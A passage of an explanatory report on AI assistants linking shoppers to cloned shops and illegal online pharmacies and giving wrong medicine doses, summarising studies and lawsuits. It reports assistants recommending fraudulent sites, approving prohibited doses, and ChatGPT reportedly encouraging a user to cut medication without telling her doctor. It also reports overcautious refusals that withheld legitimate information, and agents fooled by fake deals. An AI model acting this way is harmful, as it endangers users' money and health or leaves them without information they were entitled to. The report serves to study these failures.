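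"Risky" covered shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. Abandoned domains pose the same problem as invented addresses, because a criminal can buy a defunct shop's lapsed domain. Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even one that came with a warning. What the assistant said about the site therefore matters as much as the headline rates.

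| What the assistant did with the risky site | Share of answers that contained one |
|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% |
| Listed it without comment | 34% |
| Warned the shopper | 9% |

About 9% of all answers contained a risky site, so roughly one answer in 20 recommended one. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of its risky answers. If the three assistants gave equal numbers of answers, ChatGPT accounted for most of the warnings, and the other two warned shoppers only about 3% of the time. Gemini had the lowest rate of risky sites, but when it did include one, it seems to have been less likely than ChatGPT to warn the user.

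The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. The companies may have improved their filters, or the search results may have changed. A single measurement of this kind goes out of date quickly. Antipov also notes that Podqi used prepared questions, so the study can't show how many real shoppers followed the links or lost money. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites, while Perplexity cited its results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

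Questions about international delivery and regional websites were especially risky, with suspicious addresses in 16% of answers. Some of these answers named regional shops for brands that had none. A shopper who asks for a brand's regional websites implies that they exist, and a model that accepts the premise has to name some. Shoppers can accidentally trigger this weakness, which Unit 42 exploited deliberately. In another case, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

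A brand's collapse can leave a similar gap. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading in its original form after administrators took over on 21 January 2026, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The clothing chain Next bought the brand, and Russell & Bromley no longer had its own official website. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams for consumers, then found links to cloned Russell & Bromley shops in ChatGPT's answers. Futurism reported that asking for the brand's popular purses and bags was enough to bring up the links.

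The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT with false material. An ordinary web search that found the cloned pages would explain the result just as well. The missing official site doesn't explain every case, because TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also linked to a clone of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that was still trading and had its own website.

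For Dunelm, an assistant could have followed the simple rule of linking only to the retailer's own site. For Russell & Bromley, the correct answer was that Next now owned the brand, which no longer had a site. An assistant that must always supply a link will get such a question wrong. A shopper can lose a modest sum, like the Tom's Guide writer who lost $150 on a swimsuit after following an AI recommendation, but someone who has typed card details into a cloned site may face further charges.

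### Why smaller brands fare worse

In Netcraft's test, wrong addresses were more common for credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms than for global companies, though Netcraft published no figures by company size. Among shops, Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

Netcraft's explanation is that small brands appear less often in training data. This fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear many times in their training data.

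That explains invented addresses better than cloned shops, which an assistant finds by searching. Search results probably favour big brands because a search for a famous clothing label returns its own site, department stores, reviews and news, and a clone has to compete with all of them. A small label may have one website and a handful of mentions, so two or three clones can make up much of what the assistant reads. Large companies can also afford to pay firms like Netcraft and Podqi to get fake sites taken down.

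Tests that use only famous brands will therefore make assistants look safer than they are for customers of a local bank. Small brands are also harder to check. An assistant can confirm a phone number on the company's own website, but when the user wants the website itself, the assistant first has to establish which site is the company's. A regulator's list can identify the real site for a bank, as it can for a pharmacy, but most clothing shops are not on any such list.

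### When an agent does the shopping

Someone who opens a link from a chatbot may still notice a strange address or an 80% discount before typing in a card number. An agent that shops for its user can find the store, fill in the details and pay, and the user may not see the shop's name until the receipt arrives. Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target of phantom squatting because they can open an invented address and act on what they find there without anyone making a decision.

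It's not yet clear whether agents are more careful than people, and the early evidence isn't encouraging. In 2025, Microsoft's agents fell for scams in a simulated marketplace. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) did not class the experiment as an incident because it cost no real shopper anything. A year later, just before the Black Friday sales, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real stores and that agents often couldn't tell the difference.

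In the same week, Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) reported a test in which agents fell for a fake offer in more than a third of cases. The test didn't measure how often agents would come across a fake deal on the open web, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of real purchases by agents go to scammers.

Results also varied widely around the average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. That result doesn't guarantee safety against a cloned shop or an invented domain, but it shows that an agent can avoid this kind of mistake. The choice of model may therefore matter a great deal to someone who gives an agent their credit card.

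Agents also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to cheat them. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reported that agents failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa tested them on ordinary shopping tasks. A user whose agent often buys the wrong television may assume a purchase from a fake shop is another such mistake and delay calling the bank.

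## Illegal online pharmacies in AI search answers

An illegal online pharmacy may take its customers' money, as a fake clothes shop usually does, and may also send medicine that injures them. An AI assistant could check a pharmacy's licence before linking to it.

### What makes an online pharmacy illegal

Selling medicine online is legal in many countries if the seller follows pharmacy law. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which supports the US state boards that license pharmacies, has published criteria for a safe site. According to the American Medical Association's guide *What your patients must know about Rx shopping online*, the site should be licensed where it is located, accept only valid prescriptions, obey drug and privacy laws, and respond promptly to patients' questions. A site that sells prescription-only medicine to anyone who pays is therefore illegal,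 even if the tablets are genuine.

The US government estimates that 96% of the world's roughly 35,000 online pharmacies operate illegally (Kurtenbach, 2025, *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies*). That would leave about 1,400 legal ones, though some of those are very large.

Legality also depends on where the customer lives, because a pharmacy licensed in one country may not be allowed to post medicine to another. NABP's *Verify Before You Buy* warns that illegal pharmacies may pretend to be Canadian so that buyers assume they are strictly regulated and sell safer drugs.

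### What the buyer may receive

*Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers* (Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes orders for semaglutide that the researchers placed with six illegal sites in 2023. Semaglutide is the active ingredient of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The researchers chose sites that appeared often in search results, charged low prices and asked for no prescription.

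Three of the sites advertised Ozempic injection pens and delivered nothing. The sellers sent tracking numbers for fake courier websites, which showed the parcels stuck at customs, and then demanded a second payment of between about $480 and $1,200 to release them. Hungary's customs authority confirmed that the parcels didn't exist.

The other three sites sent vials of powder to mix with water and inject. The vials contained 29% to 39% more semaglutide than their labels stated, so a buyer who measured the dose correctly would still inject about a third too much. The laboratory found no live microbes, but all three samples contained endotoxin, the remains of bacterial cell walls. Measured purity was 8% to 14%, while the manufacturers claimed 99%.

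Six purchases are too few to establish how often this happens, and the researchers deliberately picked high-risk sellers. The purchases do show that the worse outcome can be harder to notice, because a buyer who receives a contaminated vial, unlike one whose parcel never arrives, may think the order was a success and inject the contents.

Pills carry similar risks. NABP warns of tablets that don't treat the illness, tablets bulked out with drywall or rat poison, and deadly tablets laced with fentanyl, a very strong opioid. Customers may also have their identity details stolen or pick up malware, as on any fake shopping site.

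### Registers of legal and illegal pharmacies

Anyone can look up a pharmacy in several registers.

| Register | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NABP's Not Recommended list | Sites that break US pharmacy law or practice standards | Misses many illegal sites |
| NABP's accredited digital pharmacies | Businesses that NABP has reviewed and approved | Leaves out legal pharmacies without accreditation |
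| The .pharmacy domain | Sites that NABP has verified | Many legal pharmacies use other domains |
| LegitScript's database | Sites that a private company has classed as legal, unapproved or rogue | Also misses many illegal sites |
| The EU logo | A link from the pharmacy's site to the national regulator's | Anyone can copy the image |

NABP's *2025-2026 Report of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy* (2026) counts more than 40,000 Not Recommended sites and 88 accredited digital pharmacy businesses. The accredited businesses account for tens of thousands of US pharmacies. The number of Not Recommended sites exceeds the estimated number of online pharmacies in the world, perhaps because the list includes defunct sites and sites that only direct buyers to a seller.

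Even a list of 40,000 misses many illegal sites. Like new phishing sites, illegal pharmacies often open faster than anyone can list them. In their semaglutide study, Ashraf and colleagues found 59 illegal sites through Google and Bing and checked each against two databases. NABP's database lacked 31 of them (53%), LegitScript's lacked 17 (29%), and 11 (19%) were in neither. Of the sites that sold semaglutide illegally or had links to such sellers, the busiest had an estimated 842,000 visits in three months and was in neither database.

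An assistant that linked only to approved pharmacies would avoid this problem, because a new illegal site wouldn't be on the approved list. But it would exclude legal pharmacies that had never applied for accreditation. NABP's 88 businesses are few compared with the roughly 1,400 legal sites worldwide, although one business can run several sites and many of the 1,400 are outside the United States. National licence registers would let an assistant include many of the excluded pharmacies if it could match each website to a licence.

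That match can be difficult even for people. *Identifying legitimate websites selling medicines in South Africa* reviewed 25 sites and traced 22 of them to registered pharmacies. Only one site stated the connection, and none displayed its health department registration number. Pharmacy groups were even harder to match, because each branch has its own registration.

*The dark prescription* (Chlumecký and Bever, 2025) explains that online pharmacies in the European Union must display a logo that links to the national regulator's website. But criminals copy such marks. *One in 10 Online Pharmacies Found Website Cloned for Counterfeit GLP-1s* (Drug Topics, 2026) reported that fraudsters were using stolen videos and regulators' insignia to make their sites look legitimate. A cloned site uses the name of a real pharmacy, which will be in the register, so an assistant has to compare the site's exact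 domain with the one listed there. It should also open the regulator's site directly, because a fake logo can link to a fake register.

Search companies could use these registers now. LegitScript says the world's largest search engines rely on it, and search companies already screen pharmacy advertisements.

### The 2023 test of Google and Bing

Ashraf, Mackey and Fittler (2024) call their paper, *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration*, the first study of illegal pharmacies in AI search. From 10 to 12 July 2023, they queried Google's Search Generative Experience, a forerunner of AI Overviews, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

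The prompts covered six drugs, each under both a brand name and the name of its active ingredient, for a total of 12 names. One prompt was a question about where to buy the drug online. In the other, the user said they were looking for an online pharmacy and asked for a website. Neither prompt mentioned avoiding a prescription, so an ordinary patient might have typed them.

Two of the researchers then classified every link independently and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.98). A pharmacy counted as legal if NABP or LegitScript approved it. It counted as illegal if either database rejected it or if it was plainly breaking the law, for example by selling prescription medicine without a prescription. When a link redirected, they classified the final site.

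The answers contained 262 links. Of these, 82 led to legal pharmacies, 42 to illegal ones and 138 to other pages, such as articles and telemedicine services. Illegal pharmacies accounted for 18 of Google's 136 links (13%) and 24 of Bing's 126 (19%). Of the 124 links to working pharmacies, 42 (34%) led to illegal ones. The paper's discussion gives this figure as 44 of 124, which doesn't match the paper's totals.

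For ordinary prescription drugs, 24% of Bing's links led to illegal sellers, compared with 6% of Google's. For controlled substances, which the law restricts more tightly because they can cause dependence, the figures were 7% for Bing and 27% for Google. Ashraf, Mackey and Fittler suggest that both companies had some kind of filter, but that neither worked consistently.

The results for each drug, combining its two names, show that the pattern comes from a few drugs.

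| Drug and its main use | Illegal links, Google | Illegal links, Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin (infections) | 0 of 20 | 9 of 24 |
| Omeprazole (stomach acid) | 0 of 24 | 7 of 19 |
| Semaglutide (diabetes, weight loss) | 3 of 25 | 5 of 22 |
| Sildenafil (erectile dysfunction) | 3 of 23 | 0 of 21 |
| Alprazolam (anxiety; controlled) | 10 of 20 | 1 of 23 |
| Fentanyl (severe pain; controlled) | 2 of 24 | 2 of 17 |

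Alprazolam, sold as Xanax, accounts for 10 of Google's 12 illegal links for controlled drugs. Amoxicillin and omeprazole account for 16 of Bing's 21 illegal links for prescription drugs. For semaglutide and sildenafil together, the two systems had about the same rate, with 6 of 48 links illegal for Google and 5 of 43 for Bing. The data are better evidence that each system fails on particular drugs than that either company is stricter about a whole category. The statistical tests treated each link as independent, although links in one answer come from the same search, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

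The drug name used in the search may also have affected the results. On Bing, 1 of 8 links for omeprazole led to an illegal pharmacy, compared with 6 of 11 for Prilosec, a brand of the same drug. These numbers are small, but a test that used only one name for each drug could miss a problem like this.

### From links to answers

About 16% of all the links were illegal (42 of 262), but a user sees several links at once. If the researchers ran each prompt once for each name on each system, they collected 48 answers with an average of 5.5 links. For an answer with five links, if each has a 16% chance of being illegal and the links are independent, the chance that at least one is illegal is

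1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 0.58

or 58%. A per-link rate can therefore make the problem look much smaller than it is for the user.

The links weren't independent, though, because the illegal ones clustered around certain drugs. Repeating the calculation for each drug on each system and averaging the 12 results suggests that about 46% of answers contained an illegal link. In the most extreme case, where each answer's links were either all illegal or all harmless, only 16% would contain one. The true figure was probably nearer 46% than 16%, but the paper doesn't report results by answer.

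It's also unclear whether AI search was any worse than ordinary search, because the study had no ordinary search results for comparison. In earlier work cited in the study, 380 of 1,920 Google results (20%) in 12 European countries were compromised. For semaglutide, 134 of 1,080 ordinary search results (12%) led to illegal pharmacies in the summer of 2023, compared with 8 of 47 links (17%) in AI search. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the search terms differed and some of the ordinary searches included the words "without prescription". They suggest that AI search mostly passed on a problem that search engines already had.

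In one case, Google's AI search recommended a shop for generic semaglutide that NABP had marked as Not Recommended. The team bought three vials for testing a month later, and the one from this shop contained the most endotoxin. LegitScript had no entry for the shop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the shop a warning letter, and it has since shut down.

### A safe refusal above an unsafe link

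When Ashraf, Mackey and Fittler asked Bing Chat where to buy fentanyl online, it refused to help. It explained that the drug was addictive and could kill, said that buying it without a prescription was illegal, and offered to find addiction treatment resources. The researchers considered this reply perfectly appropriate, but the first link in the "Learn more" section below it led to an illegal online pharmacy.

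The prose and the links probably came from different parts of the system. The model wrote the reply and had been trained to refuse such requests, while the search engine supplied pages that ranked well for the user's words. The researchers suspected that nobody was checking whether those pages belonged to illegal sellers. Most of the problems they saw in Bing Chat were in links in or below the reply.

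The link gave someone with an addiction what the assistant had refused to provide in the text, so a safety test that covered only the text would have counted this answer as a success. Any check on an assistant's answer therefore has to cover everything the user can click, including source lists and suggested pages. It also has to follow redirects, as the researchers did, because a harmless-looking address can forward the visitor to an illegal shop. When an assistant refuses a request, the simplest precaution is to remove the links its search found for that request and keep only links to sources of help.

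### Tests since 2023

Google and Microsoft have since replaced the systems in the study, so its percentages don't describe today's assistants. No known study repeats the test with current systems. The journal's page for *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* lists later works that cite it, some from 2026, but none has a title that suggests a repeat. The closest is about an AI search engine's answers on dietary supplements.

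The closest later test is a small Swedish study, *Understanding how AI-enhanced search applications navigate digital grey zones in Sweden* (Söderström and Sundin, 2025). It compared 12 transcripts in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and You.com answered requests for help with buying Viagra or sildenafil, its active ingredient. Copilot refused to help with Viagra but listed online sellers and prices for sildenafil. Those sellers could arrange a prescription legally, so the refusal for Viagra withheld useful information without making anyone safer. You.com at first didn't mention that Viagra requires a prescription.

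ChatGPT refused both requests and referred the user to a health professional. Söderström and Sundin found that the way a company combined search with the model affected the answers at least as much as the model's sophistication. ChatGPT and Copilot used related models but behaved quite differently. The study didn't count illegal links, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, are out of date.

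Newer evidence from gambling, which also requires a licence, suggests that the problem may persist. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026) reported that testers could push some of the biggest AI platforms to recommend illegal casinos. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* found dozens of gambling sites among chatbots' recommendations. Assistants may handle medicines more cautiously than bets, so these results don't show how often they now recommend illegal pharmacies.

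### Weight-loss drugs

A new test would be most useful for weight-loss drugs, because demand is high and sellers have moved beyond copies of approved products. *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy* (Reed, 2026) described a black market in an Eli Lilly drug that the company had not yet submitted to the FDA for approval. CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* covered two deaths with a suspected but unverified link to illicit retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug.

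Any shop that offers an unapproved drug to the public is selling it illegally. An assistant shouldn't name a seller, just as it shouldn't for a clothing brand that has no official shop. It should say that the drug isn't legally on sale and could mention clinical trials, where participants receive experimental drugs under supervision.

Approved drugs raise a different problem, because a site can prescribe them with very little medical oversight. HealthDay's *No Clinician Interaction Needed for Many Online GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Prescribers* summarised a study in which a researcher posed as a patient seeking GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes semaglutide, on 49 websites between August and December 2025. Of those sites, 45 prescribed one. The invented patient met the eligibility criteria, so the prescriptions weren't necessarily wrong. But a real customer can lie about weight or medical history,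 and a site is unlikely to notice if no clinician speaks to the patient. Checking a licence register can rule out an unlicensed seller, but it doesn't show whether a licensed one will check that the drug is safe for the person ordering it.

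## Errors in drug doses

A patient can take a harmful amount of a genuine medicine bought from a licensed pharmacy. A dose is also harder to check than a phone number because the right dose depends on the patient and the product.

### What a dose depends on

The right dose depends on the drug, its purpose and the patient. People take much less aspirin to prevent blood clots than to treat a headache. Children's doses usually depend on weight, and age can rule out a medicine entirely. Poorly functioning kidneys clear some drugs slowly, so a normal daily dose can build up to a harmful level.

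For a child's liquid medicine, the strength of the product also matters, and the calculation has two steps:

dose (mg) = weight (kg) × dose per kilogram (mg/kg)

volume (ml) = dose (mg) ÷ strength (mg/ml)

Whether the child can have that volume now depends on the minimum time between doses and the maximum for 24 hours. Adults' medicines have these limits too, and *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the US label limits for three common painkillers. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, which is called paracetamol in many other countries.

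| US product | Adult dose and interval | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg) | 2 tablets every 4–6 hours | 10 tablets (3,250 mg) |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg) | 2 caplets every 6 hours | 6 caplets (3,000 mg) |
| Advil (200 mg ibuprofen) | 1 tablet every 4–6 hours, or 2 if 1 doesn't work | 6 tablets (1,200 mg) |

Someone who took two Extra Strength caplets every six hours for 24 hours would take 4,000 mg, 1,000 mg over that product's daily limit. An assistant that checked only the interval would approve the fourth dose.

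The two Tylenol products contain the same drug, acetaminophen, but have different daily limits, both below the general US maximum of 4,000 mg. The question of how much acetaminophen an adult can take in a day therefore has at least three answers, each from a reliable source.

### How doses go wrong

Patients, doctors and pharmacists were making the classic dose errors long before AI.

| Error | Size of the mistake | What would expose it |
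|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | 10 times | A limit on the size of one dose |
| Milligrams instead of micrograms | 1,000 times | A limit on the size of one dose |
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 2.2 times | Comparing the weight with the child's age |
| Tablespoon instead of teaspoon | 3 times | Measuring in millilitres |
| Weekly medicine taken daily | 7 times | A rule about the interval |
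| Wrong liquid strength | 3 times in the example below | Reading the strength on the bottle |

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take low-dose methotrexate once a week. Someone who takes a 10 mg weekly dose every day gets 70 mg in a week, and mistakes of this kind have killed people. Software can usually catch a misplaced decimal point because the amount is absurd, but this error is harder to catch because each dose looks normal. Some cancer treatments use far larger amounts of methotrexate, so an assistant can also copy a correct dose from a reliable page but give it to a patient with a different condition.

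Assuming the wrong strength for a liquid medicine can cause an overdose even when the arithmetic is right. The following example illustrates the size of the error and is not dosing advice. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and the intended dose of acetaminophen is 15 mg/kg. The child needs 12 × 15 = 180 mg. A liquid with 160 mg per 5 ml has 32 mg/ml, so the volume is 180 ÷ 32, or about 5.6 ml. If the parent measures 5.6 ml from a product that contains 100 mg/ml, the child gets about 560 mg, roughly three times the intended dose.

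Four such doses in a day would come to about 187 mg/kg. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* (Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues, 2026) gives recommended daily maximums of 60 to 90 mg/kg and cites a textbook warning that repeated doses of 90 mg/kg a day can cause liver injury. The opposite mistake is less dangerous. The right volume of the stronger liquid is 1.8 ml, but 1.8 ml of the weaker one contains only 58 mg, which may do little for the fever.

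An assistant can't know which bottle the parent has, and the parent may not know its strength either. Alqahtani and colleagues interviewed 330 people who had brought a feverish child to a Saudi emergency department in 2022, and 93% of them didn't know the concentration of the medicine they had given. Only 24.5% had given a correct dose for the child's weight, while 35.8% had given too little, 12.1% had given too much, and 27.6% were unsure. Underdosing may be less common among parents in general, because children whose fever persisted after a low dose were probably more likely to end up in the emergency department. The study didn't involve AI, but it suggests that many parents who ask an assistant for a dose in millilitres will leave out the strength.

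Language models can invent doses as well as phone numbers. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing exam for pharmacists, several models made up drug names, dosages or side effects when the questions were obscure. Researchers can test for this problem by asking about fictitious drugs, because any dose a model gives for one must be invented. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell that a medication is fabricated.

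A model can also spoil a correct instruction by dropping part of it. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives examples from a model that turned prescribers' notes into directions for patients. Some of its directions left out how often to take the medicine or by what route, and one was unrelated to the prescription. That model is several years old, but the risk is clear with methotrexate, where "weekly" is the most important word in the instruction.

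### Tests of everyday dose questions

Kousar and colleagues ran the most direct test of dosing answers from 2026 models. They collected 230 questions from adults about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and asked eight models whether the person could take the dose. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", where "ambiguous" meant an essential detail was missing or the question needed a clinician's judgement. Two people had independently chosen an answer for each question using the US product labels, and they agreed on 222 of the 230. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted.

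| Model or strategy | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest accuracy of the eight models, but only by about 13 percentage points over always saying "no". Accuracy is a poor guide to safety here, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra were right about equally often, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. In one case, it approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. It had compared the total with the daily limit of 4,000 mg and missed the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

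Most of GPT-5.6-terra's 104 wrong answers were cautious. In 78 of them, it did not approve a permitted dose or did not firmly reject a prohibited one. A user might find those answers useless, but they would not encourage anyone to take too much. In another 17, it approved a prohibited dose. The remaining 9 were answers to ambiguous questions, and some of those may also have been approvals.

The researchers then gave the models extra help. One version of the prompt told them to check the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing details. Another supplied the facts from the product labels, and a third did both. The results for GPT-5.6-terra were:

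| Added to the prompt | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

When given the label facts, GPT-5.6-terra answered more questions correctly but approved just as many prohibited doses. Across the eight models, the median change in false approvals was zero. An assistant can copy a phone number from a bank's own page, but it has to apply a drug label's rules to the doses the user has described, and it can still do that wrongly.

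The checklist reduced false approvals for all eight models, though sometimes by making them less likely to answer at all. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly worse than always answering "yes".

Asking the same model again does little to catch errors. When GPT-5.6-terra answered each question five times, on average 93.6% of its answers matched its most common answer, which was often wrong. The models' stated confidence also differed little between right and wrong answers.

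These rates apply to two drugs and include cases with healthy margins. A dose above the label limit is not necessarily poisonous, so the number of false approvals is not an estimate of likely injuries. The models also couldn't ask for missing details during the test, as a good pharmacist would, and models newer than GPT-5.6-terra may perform better.

*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also found that two chatbots with similar accuracy made dangerous errors at different rates, in this case when advising how long patients should stop taking blood thinners before regional anaesthesia. ChatGPT matched the 2025 US guidelines 64% of the time and Gemini 62%. Too short a time could leave enough of the drug in the body to cause serious bleeding. ChatGPT made this error in 20% of cases and Gemini in 12%. ChatGPT gave no specific time in the other 16% of cases, while Gemini erred on the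 cautious side in 22%.

### Kidney function and long lists of medicines

Doctors may need to adjust some doses for older patients, many of whom have weakened kidneys and take several medicines. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a study from Leipzig, used the records of 100 patients from a geriatric hospital, who took an average of 11.4 drugs each. The researchers gave four AI assistants each patient's medicines, doses and glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, and asked whether any doses needed changing.

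The assistants were ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Scite, a research tool. The researchers asked every question in English and German and repeated it eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers. The tests took place in October 2024, although the study appeared in 2026, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The paper lists a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, after the tests had ended, so it is unclear which version answered.

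A pharmacist scored each answer out of 21 points and converted the result to a percentage. An answer could earn up to four points each for completeness, giving references, the suitability of those references, correct dose recommendations and accurate dosing, and one point for disclaimers and advice such as consulting a professional. The pharmacist deducted points for unnecessary information, misused medical terms and inappropriate language, so a score could be negative.

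ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76.2% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 42.9% in German. Scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%. For ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, quality fell as kidney function worsened (correlations between −0.215 and −0.357). Possible harm rose as kidney function worsened (correlations between 0.396 and 0.476), although the average harm was mild even for patients with severely reduced kidney function.

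A score of 76% reflects completeness and references as well as doses, so it isn't the share of doses that were right. References account for 8 of the 21 points, so an answer with perfect doses and no references can't score above 62%. An answer with entirely wrong doses could reach the same score if it were complete and well referenced. On the two items about doses, ChatGPT averaged more than 70% in English. The evidence is thinnest where errors matter most, because only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure.

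The prompt left out each drug's purpose, the patient's weight, whether the patient was on dialysis, and whether the kidney problem was recent. The researchers omitted these details to keep the cases comparable and to imitate a busy doctor's short question. They allowed no follow-up messages, so an assistant could not ask for the missing details.

Overall scores were similar when the questions were repeated, but some of the doses changed. For patients on 10 to 14 drugs, Gemini's English scores for correct dose recommendations differed by 16.9% between the two rounds.

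Newer models can still miss a kidney problem when the patient record doesn't state it outright. *RxEval* (2026) describes typical failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when they recommended medication from patient records. The models sometimes ignored a recorded allergy or a drug the patient was already taking. They also sometimes failed to infer impaired kidney function from laboratory results, and so didn't adjust the prescription. The Leipzig prompts stated kidney function, which made that part of the task easier.

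### Dose errors and other unsafe advice

Studies of AI health advice often group wrong doses with missed diagnoses, bad first aid and incomplete warnings. An early example is a 2024 study by Andrikyan and colleagues, which BMJ Group's *Don’t rely on AI chatbots for accurate, safe drug information, patients warned* summarises. They asked Bing Copilot ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs, on topics such as side effects and how to use the drug. Of the 484 answers they could compare with a drug information site, 126 (26%) contained statements that didn't match it, and 16 (3%) were completely inconsistent with it.

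The same study gives a more alarming figure of 22% for answers that could lead to severe harm or death. That figure comes from a subset of 20 answers that the researchers picked because they were inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous. It is probably a share of the individual ratings by seven experts, since 22% of 20 answers is not a whole number. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary drug question gets a deadly answer.

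Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of general advice in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They put 222 questions about adult medicine, women's health and children's health to four assistants in late 2024, and physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. The share of unsafe answers was 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.1% for Meta's Llama 3.1 (a few answers came from Llama 3.0) and 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in between. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so some of the differences may reflect individual physicians' standards.

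Most of the paper's examples are not dose errors. Assistants suggested giving water to young babies, which can kill them, and shaking a child's head to dislodge playdough from an ear. A rule requiring a label for every dose would not have prevented either answer. Assistants also usually answered without first asking about the patient, which was often enough to make the answer inadequate. This was the study's most common fault, and it is relevant to doses.

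More recent models also give some unsafe general advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found major safety errors in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, 6.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 10.0% of Grok 4.1's. Draelos and colleagues used different questions and defined errors differently, so comparing the two studies can't show whether assistants have improved.

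### Documented injuries

In October 2026, the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached her on reducing her epilepsy medicine (Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). Wan had also asked whether she could cut down her antidepressant without telling her doctor. ChatGPT reportedly said yes and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told *The New York Times* they had never heard.

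Checking the label might not have revealed the alleged mistake, because a reduced dose can still fall within the labeled range. The safe dose for Wan depended on her history of seizures and what her doctor was trying to achieve. The prescriber is the official source for a change to a prescribed medicine.

Another lawsuit, from May 2026, concerns a 19-year-old student in California who died with alcohol, the sedative alprazolam and the herbal drug kratom in his system. A toxicologist who reviewed his exchange with ChatGPT said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom. An assistant could look up the usual dose of alprazolam correctly and still give a dangerous answer, because that user should not have taken any alprazolam.

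Other well-known injuries involve no wrong dose. ScienceAlert's *Man Hospitalized With Psychiatric Symptoms Following AI Advice* describes a man whose blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with less than about 10 mg in most healthy people. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after reading in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, so the error was in the substance rather than the dose. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT discouraged a man from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung.

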